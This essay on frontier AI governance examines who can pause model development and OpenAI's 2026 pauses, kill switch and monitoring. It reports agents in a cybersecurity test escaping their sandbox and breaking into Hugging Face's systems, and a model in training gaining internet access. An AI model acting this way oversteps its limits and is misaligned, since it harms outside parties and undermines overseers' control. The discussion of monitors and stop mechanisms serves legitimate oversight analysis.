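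Carlucci and colleagues identify the main roles in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, which gives the board information that does not pass through managers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees. Its February 2025 version had company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. A committee brings more expertise than one officer, but it usually takes longer to convene, and its members can more easily assume somebody else has read the report.

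These frameworks grew out of decisions about releasing new models. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability but did not cover the earlier decision to train it. Later policies went further, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as well as deployment. These commitments apply when a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. Monitoring can also reveal that a safeguard has stopped working while the model's capabilities are unchanged. A policy worded around capabilities does not clearly cover that case, and the public documents, as noted earlier, do not name anyone who can restrict a model already in use.

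OpenAI handles individual incidents through a separate process. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises the process set out in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Automated monitors, employees or users can raise an incident, and response teams then assess its cause, scope and impact and contain it. This process suits a single misbehaving agent, but it is harder to apply when the team suspects that the same fault affects every model in training, because containing it would cost far more than an incident team can normally authorise.

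### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI reached that point twice in 2026. The main source for the first pause is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The dates for the second come from Beaumont and from The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had noticed | What it did |
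|---|---|---|
| July | Agents in an internal cybersecurity test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Stopped model output for research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume |
| 7 August | Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Both of these problems | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release |
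| 20 September | A model in training had gained limited access to the internet | Stopped the run by hand, then paused training of its most advanced models |
| 1 October | | Resumed training without internet access |

During the August pause, OpenAI continued training and evaluations on a smaller scale, partly to test its safeguards. Some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant part of the work involving Astra, which could resume only once it met the new security requirements.

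In its account of August, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or body that ordered the pause. The company also declined to say when the slowdown began, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many days passed between the July incident and the decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause before the leadership ordered one.

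The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced that month has a similar weakness. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, and "those teams" are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's internal instructions may name one person to do this. If they don't, each team could wait for the other two, which is the diffusion of responsibility that Carlucci and colleagues describe. In the September incident, staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

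The condition for ending the second pause was also a matter of judgement. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Carlucci and colleagues propose a stricter condition for when a model has outgrown its safeguards and caused a loss. The company would first review everything the model did while the safeguards were inadequate, and would run it again only after tests had shown that the new safeguards could handle the abilities it had displayed. If the company published a summary of the test results, outsiders could judge whether its confidence was justified.

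During the pause, OpenAI published draft guidelines for future training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that, under the guidelines, a priority alert should call the person on duty and pause the affected run automatically. Automatic pausing removes the decision that caused most of the delay in September. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by staff or the public.

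Control Room, the system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, followed on 9 November. Raj explains that each job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job receives an identifying number when it starts. To stop the job, someone marks this number as stopped, and Control Room denies the job's requests for output. This does not depend on the job's own code, which is important because researchers write that code themselves and change it often.

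Either a person or a monitoring system can give the order to stop, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. An automatic rule suits this case because a model in training should never have internet access under the new arrangements, so there is little to debate. An ambiguous remark in a model's reasoning would be a much worse trigger for an automatic stop.

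OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether it stops jobs too often or too rarely. The system also leaves the job's other code running and cannot undo what an agent has already done, so staff still have to find and repair any damage.

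OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even a decision as slow as the one in September would have come in time. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after the incident and knew what the monitors needed to find. A fairer test would use incidents that the engineers had not seen.

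### Authority outside the company

A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that continue. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that they might find it hard to agree. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, starting with proof that people can monitor the model well enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass the check. Whether a particular company had to stop would depend on those details.

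The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors will have started work.

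Safety teams could give someone a clear responsibility, and auditors could add some accountability, but neither gives anyone outside a company the authority to stop it. Companies also hire their own auditors, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but their work is still useful when the law holds them accountable for it.

Amodei wants the government to have the authority to decide what to do when monitoring shows a problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators had time to examine the stronger model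 first. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company as large as Anthropic can pay for assessments that might ruin a new competitor, and its staff know more about the subject than most officials who would write the rules. Support from other leading developers does not remove the suspicion, because they would all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

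The plan applies to frontier developers, though, so its costs would fall first on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Whether it became a barrier to smaller companies would depend on how the law defined a frontier developer, who could change that definition, and whether the evaluators depended on the industry for their next job. Critics could press for safeguards on each of these points. The charge of regulatory capture concerns who would benefit from the law, not whether companies can be trusted to stop themselves when monitoring shows a problem.

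A government that could block training would need good feedback to use that power well, but regulators are further from the model than any other controller. Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of that feedback. Officials would also have the opposite incentive to the engineer on call, since the public would blame them for approving a run that caused harm but would rarely hear about a safe run they had blocked. A law could counter this by requiring them to give reasons and decide by a deadline. Legislators would then have to choose what happens if officials miss the deadline. OpenAI's rule for its own staff is to pause, but the companies would probably resist a government applying the same default.
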